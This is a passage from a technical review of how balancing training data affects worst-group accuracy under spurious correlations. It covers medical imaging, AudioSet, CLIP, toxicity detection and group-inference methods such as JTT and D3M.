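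Median worst-group accuracy was also very low, at 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, which suggests that the networks missed most of the patients with the disease in at least one hospital. Balancing made the disease equally rare at both hospitals, but it also raised the overall rate slightly, from 5.1% to 6.8% in the pneumonia example. A network that predicts disease more often will miss fewer cases, so some of the benefit may have nothing to do with hospitals. A lower cut-off for predicting disease might have produced that part without deleting any data.

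A smaller study of chest X-rays, *MIMM-X* (2025), was more favourable to rebalancing. It planted both sex and age as shortcuts for detecting fluid around the lungs. Only rebalancing and the paper's own method, which separates disease features from shortcut features, performed well when the test set reversed the correlations. *MIMM-X* objects that rebalancing needs a much larger training set to begin with, which a hospital with very uneven data may not have.

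### Sound clips with 527 labels

AudioSet contains ten-second YouTube clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound. Nearly half of the training clips contain music, but only about one in 38,000 contains the sound of a toothbrush. The classes are imbalanced, but the dataset was not built to include a spurious correlation. The usual score gives every kind of sound equal weight, so researchers often repeat clips with rare sounds during training.

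*Dataset balancing can hurt model performance* (Moore, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) tested balancing on the 16,591 public AudioSet test clips and on an "internal" set that combines them with 22,573 unpublished clips. Most of the researchers had helped to create AudioSet, and they had collected labels for the unpublished clips in the same way.

They also varied the degree of balancing. If $p_k$ is the share of training clips that contain sound $k$, each clip appears in proportion to

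$$\left(\frac{1}{p_k}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $k$ is the rarest sound in the clip. With $\beta = 0$, the data stay as they are. With $\beta = 1$, a clip with a toothbrush appears 18,102 times for each appearance of a clip with only music.

| $\beta$ | Appearances of a toothbrush clip | Mean average precision, public | Mean average precision, internal | $d'$, public | $d'$, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
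| 0 | 1 | 42.1% | 33.0% | 2.797 | 2.797 |
| 0.5 | about 135 | 43.9% | 33.2% | 2.849 | 2.787 |
| 1 | 18,102 | 43.5% | 32.5% | 2.828 | 2.768 |

Average precision measures how well a model ranks clips that contain a sound above clips that don't. It depends on how common the sound is in the test set, so the public and internal figures aren't directly comparable. The other measure, $d'$, is a rescaled AUC that doesn't depend on how common the sound is. Without balancing, $d'$ is the same on both sets, which suggests that they are about equally difficult.

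Full balancing raised both mean average precision and $d'$ on the public set and lowered both on the internal one. The internal set includes the public clips, so the loss on the unpublished clips alone was presumably larger. Partial balancing did better than full balancing on both sets. Mean average precision peaked at $\beta = 0.5$ on the public set and $0.3$ on the internal one, while $d'$ peaked at $0.3$ on both. All these effects are small. For example, the fall in $d'$ from 2.797 to 2.768 corresponds to a fall in AUC from about 0.976 to 0.975.

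Surprisingly, rare sounds gained no more from balancing than common ones. Moore and colleagues suggest that repeating a clip adds no variety, and that a large network may already have learned what it can from the few clips available. Balancing clearly sped up training: the balanced model peaked after 33 million examples and the unbalanced one after 104 million. In an earlier paper, removing balancing lowered mean average precision by 8.3 points, compared with 1.4 points in this study. Moore and colleagues suspect that the earlier paper's unbalanced model hadn't finished training.

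In *No Class Left Behind*, Ebbers, Germain and colleagues (2025) tested balancing again with newer models. Light balancing, in which each toothbrush clip appeared about six times, worked best for a model with no earlier training on sound. Rare sounds tended to do best with less balancing than common ones, possibly because the model overfits to them sooner. Stronger balancing worked better when they fine-tuned a model that had already learned from unlabelled audio, though they trained that model only once per setting. They tested only on the public set, so their best settings could share the weakness that Moore and colleagues found.

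### Image-text models

CLIP models learn to match images with captions. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether balancing the training data would weaken links between gender and occupation, such as between men and pilots. They trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs from the web.

They gave each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman, $\pi$ the desired share of such pairs, and $y$ 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The weights have to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

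$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y] = 0.$$

The left-hand condition fixes the overall share of women. Together, the two conditions remove the correlation between gender and the occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then sampled the data according to the weights, removing about 10% of it.

Balancing made the models worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. But it improved image classification on average. It also reduced the models' association of gender with occupation and their general tendency to match unrelated images with "man" rather than "woman".

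Balancing improved classification and hurt retrieval because it removed many pictures of people, cutting the number of objects labelled "adult" by about a quarter. Few images in ImageNet and similar classification tests show people, so more of the models' training went to what those tests measure. But in COCO, one of the two retrieval tests, about 40% of the images have captions that mention people. To check this explanation, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues randomly deleted examples with people, without balancing anything, and got the same pattern. They could largely avoid the retrieval loss by replacing gendered words in captions with neutral ones such as "person", which let them keep the examples.

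The loss disappeared in a later experiment, which filtered out pairs whose image and text didn't match well and then trained a newer model, SigLIP, on ten billion examples.

| SigLIP | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, no examples given | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, correct caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, correct image among the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |
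| Largest gender gap for any occupation, FairFace photographs | 38.8 | 29.9 |

The model, the filter and the amount of training all changed at once, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. The remaining gender gap is also large. Balancing more attributes didn't reliably help. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also removed gender's correlation with some 40 objects, such as briefcases and computers, the general preference for "man" fell further, but the links with occupations were stronger than under simple balancing. They think the extra conditions conflict with the original ones when the data can't satisfy them all.

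Switching to balanced data for the last tenth of training was enough to reduce the general preference for one gender, but the links between gender and occupation changed only gradually as more of the training used balanced data.

### Content moderation

CivilComments is a standard benchmark, but worst-group accuracy doesn't measure everything that matters to a website that uses a toxicity model to remove comments. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) trained a small language model on 160,000 comments from the same source as CivilComments, with and without group weights, and measured how it ranked comments by toxicity.

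Surana measured the probability that a toxic comment that doesn't mention a given identity, such as Muslim, ranks above a harmless comment that does. Group weighting raised this probability by 0.06 to 0.12 for all eight identities, so harmless comments about these groups were less likely to rank above toxic ones. Surana also measured the reverse, the probability that a toxic comment mentioning an identity ranks above a harmless one that doesn't, for the four identities with enough toxic comments.

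| Identity | Harmless mentions ranked correctly, ERM → weighted | Toxic mentions ranked correctly, ERM → weighted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.780 → 0.884 | 0.948 → 0.830 |
| Christian | 0.912 → 0.972 | 0.951 → 0.831 |
| Female | 0.880 → 0.940 | 0.954 → 0.852 |
| Male | 0.865 → 0.925 | 0.964 → 0.857 |

For all four, the loss was larger than the gain. The weighted model ranked comments within each identity no better than before. It mostly moved all comments that mention an identity, harmless and toxic alike, too far down the toxicity ranking. ERM had ranked harmless comments about these groups too high, while the weighted model ranked abusive ones too low. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926.

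The model's confidence also became less reliable. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual rates of toxicity tripled, from 0.013 to 0.042. Most harmless comments received lower scores, but a few received extremely high ones. ERM never gave a harmless comment about white people more than a 99% probability of being toxic, while the weighted model did so for 3.8% of them and group DRO for 3.3%. For each method, that is fewer than a dozen comments in this test set, but a website that automatically removes everything above 99% would have deleted them.

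### Languages in training data

Developers of language models face a related choice when they decide how much text to include from each language. They have a limited amount of training to divide among the languages, with no label or shortcut involved, and equal shares are not always best.

*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained models on English, Dutch and Chinese text totaling 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Giving one language somewhat more than a third of the data improved results in all three. However, the paper compared several uneven splits with a single even one and ran each only once, so the best uneven split could easily have won by luck. The paper calls its results descriptive.

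*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports a similar experiment with South African languages. Training on a mix with less Afrikaans and English and more text in nine Bantu languages generally gave worse results on classifying news and finding names in text. On six other tasks, both versions of the model scored near chance. The paper's explanation is that the model needed as much good text as possible, and most of it was in the larger languages. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) compromised by training their model first on a balanced mix, to help it connect the languages, and later on more high-quality text from the languages with the most data.

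### What the failures have in common

A shortage of data explains some of the failures. Andersen and colleagues tested ten clinical datasets, two of which illustrate this. In a dataset of 5,636 people, about 3% of whom died of cardiovascular disease, undersampling lowered the AUC from 0.73 to 0.65, while oversampling left it unchanged. In a dataset of 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements from intensive care, 1.85% of them dangerously low, undersampling still left a large training set, and the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

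Balancing made the model better at ranking patients by risk, but it raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.016 to 0.118. Giving every measurement the same risk of 1.85% would have produced an error of only 0.018, so the balanced model's probabilities were useless without correction.

Small datasets can't fully explain the harm, because AudioSet has 1.7 million training clips and the image-text models were trained on a billion examples. AudioSet has too few different clips with a toothbrush, and repeating the existing ones doesn't add any. In the image-text data, gender is tied to the presence of people, so balancing one changed the other. Randomly deleting people revealed this, and the same check is useful in general. If deleting the same kind of example at random has the same effect as balancing, the effect doesn't come from removing the correlation.

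Balancing can also fail because a group's share of the training data doesn't always affect the model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. On chest X-rays, the share of older patients made no difference to accuracy on older patients. But on photographs of skin, a model trained without any images from one source was almost ten points less accurate on images from that source.

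They propose that the effect depends on how differently the model represents the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the groups' internal representations among examples with the same label, which is 0 if the groups look identical to the model and 1 if they don't overlap. If two models share these representations but trained on different group shares, their accuracies on a group $a$ satisfy

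$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|,$$

where the last term is the difference in their overall accuracies. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and equal overall accuracy, changing the group shares can't move accuracy on either group by more than two points. A large $\varepsilon$ allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one.

The pattern held when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two large X-ray models. Balancing by gender or race did little, while balancing by the type of X-ray or the angle of view raised mean group accuracy by two or three points. They suggest measuring the distance before balancing the data. But their groups mostly differ in appearance rather than in how often the label occurs, so a small benefit in their experiments doesn't mean balancing is pointless when an attribute also acts as a shortcut.

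The choice of test set can hide any of these problems. AudioSet's creators made the public test set more balanced than the data it came from. Full balancing appeared to help on that set, but the benefit disappeared on the more skewed internal set. Moore and colleagues recommend using separate validation data to choose the degree of balancing, as with any other training setting. That only works if the validation data resemble the data the model will be used on. Collecting data the same way may not ensure this, since the same people had collected both test sets by the same procedure.

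## What can be balanced when group labels are missing?

Without group labels, a practitioner can still balance the classes. Whether this helps the worst group depends largely on which class that group belongs to. Alternatively, the practitioner can guess the groups from a trained model's mistakes or internal features, then balance the guessed groups. This can provide much of the benefit of real group labels, although several such methods still need some real group labels for tuning.

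### Balancing the classes alone

Class subsampling deletes examples only from the larger classes. A small group therefore makes up a larger share of the data if it belongs to the smallest class, but loses examples if it belongs to a larger one.

| Group | Examples, before → after | Share of training set, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 → about 56 | 3.8% → 2.5% |
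| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 56 → 56 | 1.2% → 2.5% |
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 → 1,387 | 0.85% → 2.9% |
| CivilComments: not toxic, identity | 90,337 → about 11,600 | 33.6% → 18.9% |
| CivilComments: toxic, no identity | 12,731 → 12,731 | 4.7% → 20.9% |

In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, class subsampling helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds. They attribute the difference to whether the small group is in the smaller or larger class. Blond men, the only really small group in CelebA, belong to the smaller class, so subsampling removes none of them. Waterbirds has a small group in its larger class, and subsampling deletes 70% of it. Subsampling hurt on Waterbirds with three families of image networks.

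*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) points out that balancing the classes also balances the groups to some degree. But it doesn't change the mix of attributes within a class. Men make up 5.7% of blond people in CelebA before and after balancing, and the odds that a woman is blond remain about 15 times the odds for a man. Gender also becomes more useful for predicting hair color. In the original data, answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is right 55% of the time, far less often than always answering "not blond". In the class-balanced data, the same rule is right 71% of the time, while a constant answer is right half the time.

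Class balancing can still raise accuracy on blond men, because it corrects for the rarity of blond hair. Suppose again that the evidence of hair colour follows a bell curve and gives the right answer 91% of the time when used alone. Among rules that also use gender, the best one for the original mix classifies 46% of blond men correctly, compared with 71% for the best one for the class-balanced mix.

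The scores Idrissi and colleagues measured only partly fit the counts. Class subsampling did worse than ERM on Waterbirds (82.4% against 85.5% worst-group accuracy) and much worse on CivilComments (51.2% against 61.3%). On CelebA it matched a well-tuned ERM model. They advise against class subsampling and suggest that random deletion may remove the whole worst group. That can't have happened on these datasets. On Waterbirds, a random draw nearly always keeps between 40 and 70 landbirds on water, and on CelebA it deletes no blond men.

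Some of the differences are probably noise. On MultiNLI, class subsampling scored 2.7 points below ERM even though it removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs. The 3.1-point loss on Waterbirds is only slightly larger, so it would be weak evidence without the later experiments by LaBonte and colleagues.

The ten-point loss on CivilComments is too large for that explanation. Class subsampling leaves four groups of roughly 19,000, 11,600, 12,700 and 17,800 comments, and it scored 51.2%. Group subsampling leaves 12,700 in each, which is less data in total, but it scored 71.8%. Training sets this similar should not produce results 20 points apart. LaBonte and colleagues also found class subsampling stable on CivilComments, so the 51.2% may reflect something particular to the original runs.

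### Oversampled classes can collapse late in training

Class oversampling and class loss weighting delete no data, so they avoid the problem on Waterbirds. But LaBonte and colleagues found that both can fail badly in long training runs. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a modern image network, on CelebA's photographs and BERT on CivilComments' text, without early stopping. Under both methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. Hill and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 for the photographs, also found class oversampling a poor choice on these two datasets.

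LaBonte and colleagues believe that the model overfits to the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men. Class oversampling on CelebA draws each blond person 5.7 times as often as each other person, or about 67 times versus 12 over the paper's 20 training epochs. With so many repeats, the model can memorise the 1,387 blond men instead of learning to recognise blond hair on men in general.

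They did not test this explanation directly, and repetition can't be the full explanation. In their 100-epoch Waterbirds runs, class oversampling drew each waterbird more than 200 times, yet worst-group accuracy did not collapse. However, the classes in Waterbirds are less imbalanced, at 3.3 to 1, than those in CelebA (5.7 to 1) or CivilComments (7.8 to 1). The return to the unbalanced level also fits the theory that weights lose their effect once a model fits every example.

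Using group labels to balance the training set does not prevent the collapse. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a master's thesis from the same research group, Zhang (2025) repeated the experiment with groups balanced instead of classes. Worst-group accuracy again fell sharply during training, with both oversampling and loss weighting on CelebA and CivilComments, and with loss weighting on MultiNLI. Group oversampling draws each CelebA image of a blond man about 29 times per epoch, compared with three times for class oversampling.

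Early stopping can prevent the collapse. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose when to stop, so the collapse did not appear in their best scores. Class oversampling was still sensitive to the other settings, and its five best combinations of settings on CivilComments scored from 52.6% to 68.3%. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, class oversampling lost an average of 6.5 points over the four benchmarks and class subsampling lost 8.5, so subsampling by class lacks the stability of subsampling by group.

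### Deleting only part of the larger class

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise they call mixture balancing. It deletes examples at random from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 3:1, then oversamples the smaller class so that training batches contain equal numbers of each. Choosing a ratio of 1:1 gives ordinary class subsampling, and keeping the original ratio gives ordinary class oversampling.

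On CivilComments, a 3:1 ratio keeps about 91,500 of the 238,500 non-toxic comments. The sampler then draws each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one, instead of nearly eight times as often under full oversampling. The model trains on more varied non-toxic comments than after full subsampling, and on fewer repeats of toxic comments than under full oversampling.

| Dataset | Best class-balancing method | Worst-group accuracy |
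|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | mixture, 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | subsampling | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | mixture, 3:1 | 77.6% |

The gain on Waterbirds is small, since plain class oversampling scored 79.9%, and each figure averages only three runs. On CelebA the mixture did not beat subsampling but greatly reduced the collapse. The deletion step matters, because when LaBonte and colleagues kept all the data and only drew the classes in a milder ratio, the batches were still unbalanced and the results were worse.

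The ratio must also be tuned, but this doesn't require group labels. On all three datasets, choosing the method and ratio by worst-class accuracy on the validation set gave the same result as choosing them by worst-group accuracy.

Whether a larger model helps also depends on how the classes are balanced. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3 million to about 100 million parameters. With the best balancing method for each dataset, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. Zhang reports that with mixture balancing on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger models did no better or got worse, and the decline was most severe on CivilComments.

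At least for pretrained networks, these results qualify the finding of Sagawa and colleagues that large models rely more on the shortcut. But larger ResNets did not improve on CelebA even with balanced classes, and accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once the model was large enough to fit all the training data.

### Guessing the groups from a model's mistakes

JTT, the method of *Just Train Twice*, is an early example of guessing the groups. The training examples that its first model, the identification model, misclassifies form an error set $E$. The final model then minimises

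$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of times each example in the error set appears. The method assumes that a model learns the shortcut early, so that its first mistakes fall mostly on examples where the shortcut fails.

The guesses include most of the worst group, but also many other examples. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of the set. On CelebA, it contained 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9% of the set. The paper's figures imply the following composition.

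| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | about 1% |
| Blond men | 1% | 9% |
| Blond women | 14% | 76% |
| Men who are not blond | 41% | 13% |
| Women who are not blond | 44% | under 1% |

More than half of the Waterbirds error set comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water. About 85% of the CelebA error set is blond. The identification model makes many mistakes on the rarer class, so JTT, which is meant to balance the groups, also balances the classes to a large extent.

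Removing all the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered that accuracy by only 0.7 points. The error set's benefit therefore seems to come from how many examples of each group the final model is trained on, and hardly at all from finding informative pictures.

It also helps to explain why plain class oversampling did slightly better than JTT in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

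JTT still needs group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. JTT is sensitive to how long the identification model is trained. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well. The model makes mistakes in all groups if it is stopped much earlier, and too few mistakes if it is trained much longer.

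A small number of labels can be enough. JTT kept its accuracy with 119 labelled validation pictures for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA, but halving the number for Waterbirds lowered its accuracy there to 76.0%. A random sample of 993 CelebA pictures contains only about nine blond men, so a result this good may be partly luck.

### Using losses and features instead of mistakes

More recent methods replace JTT's list of mistakes with other signals. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) ranks the examples of each class by their loss under a fully trained ERM model. It keeps only the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest, and retrains just the last layer on these. The high-loss examples come disproportionately from the minority group and the low-loss ones from the majority group.

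They prove when such a selection can balance the groups exactly, if it may take different numbers from the two ends. Suppose the model's scores for each group within a class follow a bell curve, with means $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\text{maj}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\text{maj}}$. If the minority's scores are more spread out, a suitable selection always exists. If the majority's are, the minority's share $\varepsilon$ of the class has to satisfy, among other conditions,

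$$\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \;\ge\; -\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\min})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2)} - \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

This means the minority must be at least as common as the majority at some score. If the minority is 5% of the class and the majority's scores are 25% more spread out, the two means must be at least 1.75 minority standard deviations apart. The method therefore works only when the model treats the two groups very differently, which is also when balancing is most needed.

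Ghaznavi and colleagues also try to tune without group labels. They use an existing algorithm to split part of the validation set, based on the trained model's predictions, into two "environments" in which the features relate differently to the label. They then choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing combination of environment and class.

NSF, the method of Li and colleagues, instead assigns an example to the minority if its features lie nearest the centre of another class. In their simplified model, this separates the groups correctly if

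$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of each class that follows the correlation and $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. When 95% of each class follows the correlation, the spurious feature has to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature. When 60% does, it has to be more than twice as strong.

The table lists average accuracy, measured on a test set with a mix similar to the training set's, followed by worst-group accuracy. For loss-based sampling, it lists only worst-group accuracy.

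| | ERM | JTT | Loss-based sampling | Loss-based sampling | NSF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group labels | none in training | for tuning | for tuning | none | none | for training and tuning |
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 95.7 / 91.1 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 88.7 / 84.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 75.1 | – | 80.4 / 73.1 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
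| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 68.0 | – | 87.2 / 79.5 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

The gains over ERM are large, although this ERM baseline is much weaker than the tuned one of Idrissi and colleagues. CelebA is the better test of loss-based sampling and NSF because both retrain on validation data, which in Waterbirds is already balanced between backgrounds before any groups are guessed.

Loss-based sampling without group labels has no scores on the two text datasets because the two environments did not separate the groups in them. The minority group's share of a class differed between the environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points in datasets with strong spurious correlations, but by only 0.8 points among toxic comments in CivilComments.

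Li and colleagues acknowledge that NSF should also struggle with weak shortcuts, yet it has its largest lead on CivilComments, where the shortcut is weakest. The comments it guesses to be in the minority there may mostly be ones that are hard to classify for reasons other than the shortcut.

Guessing the groups, unlike relying on recorded labels, can pick up a shortcut that nobody annotated. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, only one of them labeled. Loss-based sampling without any group labels reached 82.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.6% for DFR and 73.1% for group DRO, which balance or protect only recorded groups.

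### What wrong guesses cost

On CelebA, methods that guess the groups did worse than group DRO, which uses real group labels, on both average and worst-group accuracy. JTT and NSF lost about seven points of average accuracy, while group DRO lost fewer than three. JTT's loss may come from its error set, in which blond women far outnumber blond men. This would teach the final model to predict blond hair too readily, causing errors on the large majority of people who are not blond.

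Completely wrong group guesses lower average accuracy and barely help the worst group. When Li and colleagues replaced their inferred groups on Waterbirds with random ones in the step that adjusts the features, average accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.6%. Worst-group accuracy was 74.0%, barely above ERM.

Kumar gives the most detailed record of right and wrong guesses. Without using group labels at any step, the method blurs each training picture and flags those for which a fully trained model's predicted class changes. Kumar reasons that blurring preserves a shortcut such as the background but removes the fine details that a memorised picture depends on. The flagged and unflagged pictures in each class then serve as groups for oversampling.

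| Group | Flagged | ERM accuracy | With guessed groups | With real groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is more than four fifths of the gain from using real group labels. Kumar puts the loss on the majority groups at one to two points, but only landbirds on land lost that much. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 97.0% to 96.0%. These results come from one training run on one dataset, with a single blur setting. ERM can reach 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when researchers tune it with group labels.

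The blur test flagged 462 pictures, but only 169 of them were from the minority groups, and it missed another 71 minority pictures. Kumar argues that the misses matter more than the false alarms because giving extra weight to a majority picture does little harm. This is right for a single picture. A missed landbird on water is pooled with about 3,300 unflagged landbirds, and the sampler draws it only about a third as often as ordinary training would.

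In total, however, the false alarms do more to preserve the shortcut, because they are so numerous that about two thirds of the flagged landbirds are on land. The counts imply that the sampler draws landbirds in the following mix.

| Groups used for oversampling | Share of drawn landbirds that are on water |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 5% |
| Kumar's guesses | 18% |
| The same guesses without the misses | 21% |
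| The same guesses without the false alarms | 51% |
| Real groups | 50% |

There are fewer false alarms among waterbirds, and the share of waterbirds on land rises from 5% to 26%. This may be why waterbirds on land gained 23.5 of the 28.5 points that real group labels would give, while landbirds on water gained only 3.2 of 11.9. Across both classes, the background still predicts the label for 78% of the pictures drawn, compared with 95% in ordinary training and 50% with real group labels.

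## Can one remove far fewer examples?

Group subsampling deletes examples at random, so it often has to discard most of the training set. Newer methods first score each training example, then delete those that contribute most to the model learning the shortcut. On one dataset of faces, this required deleting about a third as many examples as full balancing. On other datasets, similar methods still discard most of the data. Papers introducing these methods often describe the loss of accuracy as small or absent, but few measure it on test data as skewed as the training data. Where the loss can be checked from the published figures, average accuracy usually falls.

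### Deleting the examples that hurt the worst groups

In 2024, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, introduced D3M, short for "data debiasing with datamodels". A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how well a model will do on one example $z$, given the set $D$ of examples it trained on. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of $z$, then

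$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau_i(z).$$

Each coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ estimates how much training example $i$ helps the prediction on $z$, or harms it if the coefficient is negative. D3M uses these coefficients as follows.

1. Train a model on the whole training set and measure its mean loss $\ell_g$ on each group of a validation set with group labels.
2. Estimate $\tau_i(z)$ for every training example and every validation example. Jain and colleagues use a method called TRAK, which compares the directions in which the two examples would push the model's parameters. They average the result over 100 training runs.
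3. Average the coefficients over the validation examples in each group, which gives $\tau_i(g)$, the effect of training example $i$ on group $g$.
4. Combine the groups into one score, with more weight on groups that have a high loss:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\beta \ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\beta \ell_g}}.$$

5. Delete every training example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest with ERM.

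Jain and colleagues set $\beta = 1$, so a group whose loss is one unit higher than another's counts 2.7 times as much. With $\beta = 0$, all groups would count equally, as they do under group balancing. With a very large $\beta$, only the worst group would count, even if others also did badly.

D3M needs group labels only for the validation set, and a variant, Auto-D3M, needs none. Within each class, Auto-D3M looks for validation examples that depend on different training examples from the rest, and treats them as a group. On MultiNLI, however, the researchers inspected the candidate splits and picked the one that separated sentence pairs with negation words from those without, so that result relied on knowing the shortcut.

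The paper reports the number of deletions for only one dataset, CelebA-Age, where the task is to tell young faces from old ones and gender is the spurious attribute. The dataset has 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority pictures, so full balancing would delete 30,000. D3M did best after deleting about 10,000, a fifth of the training set. Deleting every picture with a negative score removes slightly more than the best number.

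The table gives the mean of the group accuracies, followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA, hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 78.0 / 56.7 | 82.6 / 45.9 | 83.4 / 57.9 | 80.9 / 67.2 |
| Group subsampling | training, validation | 77.6 / 68.5 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 87.0 / 85.5 | 73.6 / 67.8 |
| Group oversampling | training, validation | 80.7 / 75.6 | 90.4 / 88.4 | 86.5 / 81.2 | 78.6 / 68.4 |
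| D3M | validation | 81.1 / 75.6 | 91.1 / 90.0 | 91.5 / 87.2 | 81.5 / 75.5 |
| Auto-D3M | none | 80.1 / 76.0 | 91.0 / 83.8 | 90.4 / 81.0 | – / 75.0 |

On all four datasets, D3M had higher worst-group accuracy than full balancing by subsampling. Its seven-point lead on CelebA-Age is less impressive because oversampling did just as well there without deleting any examples, although it needs group labels for the whole training set. The subsampled models may also have trained too briefly. On Waterbirds they had at most 20 epochs, whereas the best subsampled model of Idrissi and colleagues needed about 175. The MultiNLI result is more convincing, since both kinds of balancing barely improved on ERM there, while D3M gained eight points.

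Some of the benefit probably comes from removing wrong labels. The pictures with the worst scores in CelebA-Age included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with stubble, and many of these labels were wrong. When Jain and colleagues deleted the five worst categories of this kind, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, about the same as with full balancing.

They also write that their approach can preserve accuracy on skewed data, but the means in the table give every group equal weight and so don't test this. For hair colour in CelebA, the published figures are enough to show a loss. The four group accuracies under D3M average 91.1%, and the lowest is 90.0%. Even if every group but the largest were at that minimum, average accuracy on the training mix would be no higher than 91.9%. By the same reasoning, ERM's average is at least 92.7%, and other studies report about 95%.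 D3M therefore lowered accuracy on skewed data by at least 0.8 points, and more likely by three or more.

An experiment on ImageNet did measure overall accuracy, which fell from 64.0% to between 63.7% and 63.9%. But each run tried to fix only one of the 1,000 classes, so a trade-off within that class, which makes up 0.1% of the test pictures, would barely affect overall accuracy.

### A few hard examples can teach the shortcut

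Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, asked which training examples teach a model to use a spurious feature. They scored the difficulty of each example by the model's error early in training,

$$\text{difficulty}_i = \|p_i - y_i\|_2,$$

where $p_i$ lists the probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Other papers call this score EL2N. With two classes, it is just the probability of the wrong class times $\sqrt{2}$.

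They first scored the photographs in CIFAR-10 by difficulty, then drew a line through 100 pictures of one class, or 0.2% of the training set. They trained a new network on this data and tested it on pictures of another class with the same line. When the 100 training pictures were the hardest of their class, the network mistook almost all of the test pictures for that class. When they were the easiest, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped, and it almost never made this mistake in the test.

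In a similar experiment on MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 contradictions, after removing all pairs that already had a negation word. Without the added word, worst-group accuracy was 67.4%. It fell to 1.0% when the word was in the 100 hardest contradictions and to 55.2% when it was in the 100 easiest. They conclude that easy examples don't contribute to spurious correlations, but a loss of 12 points from 100 sentence pairs suggests that easy examples contribute somewhat.

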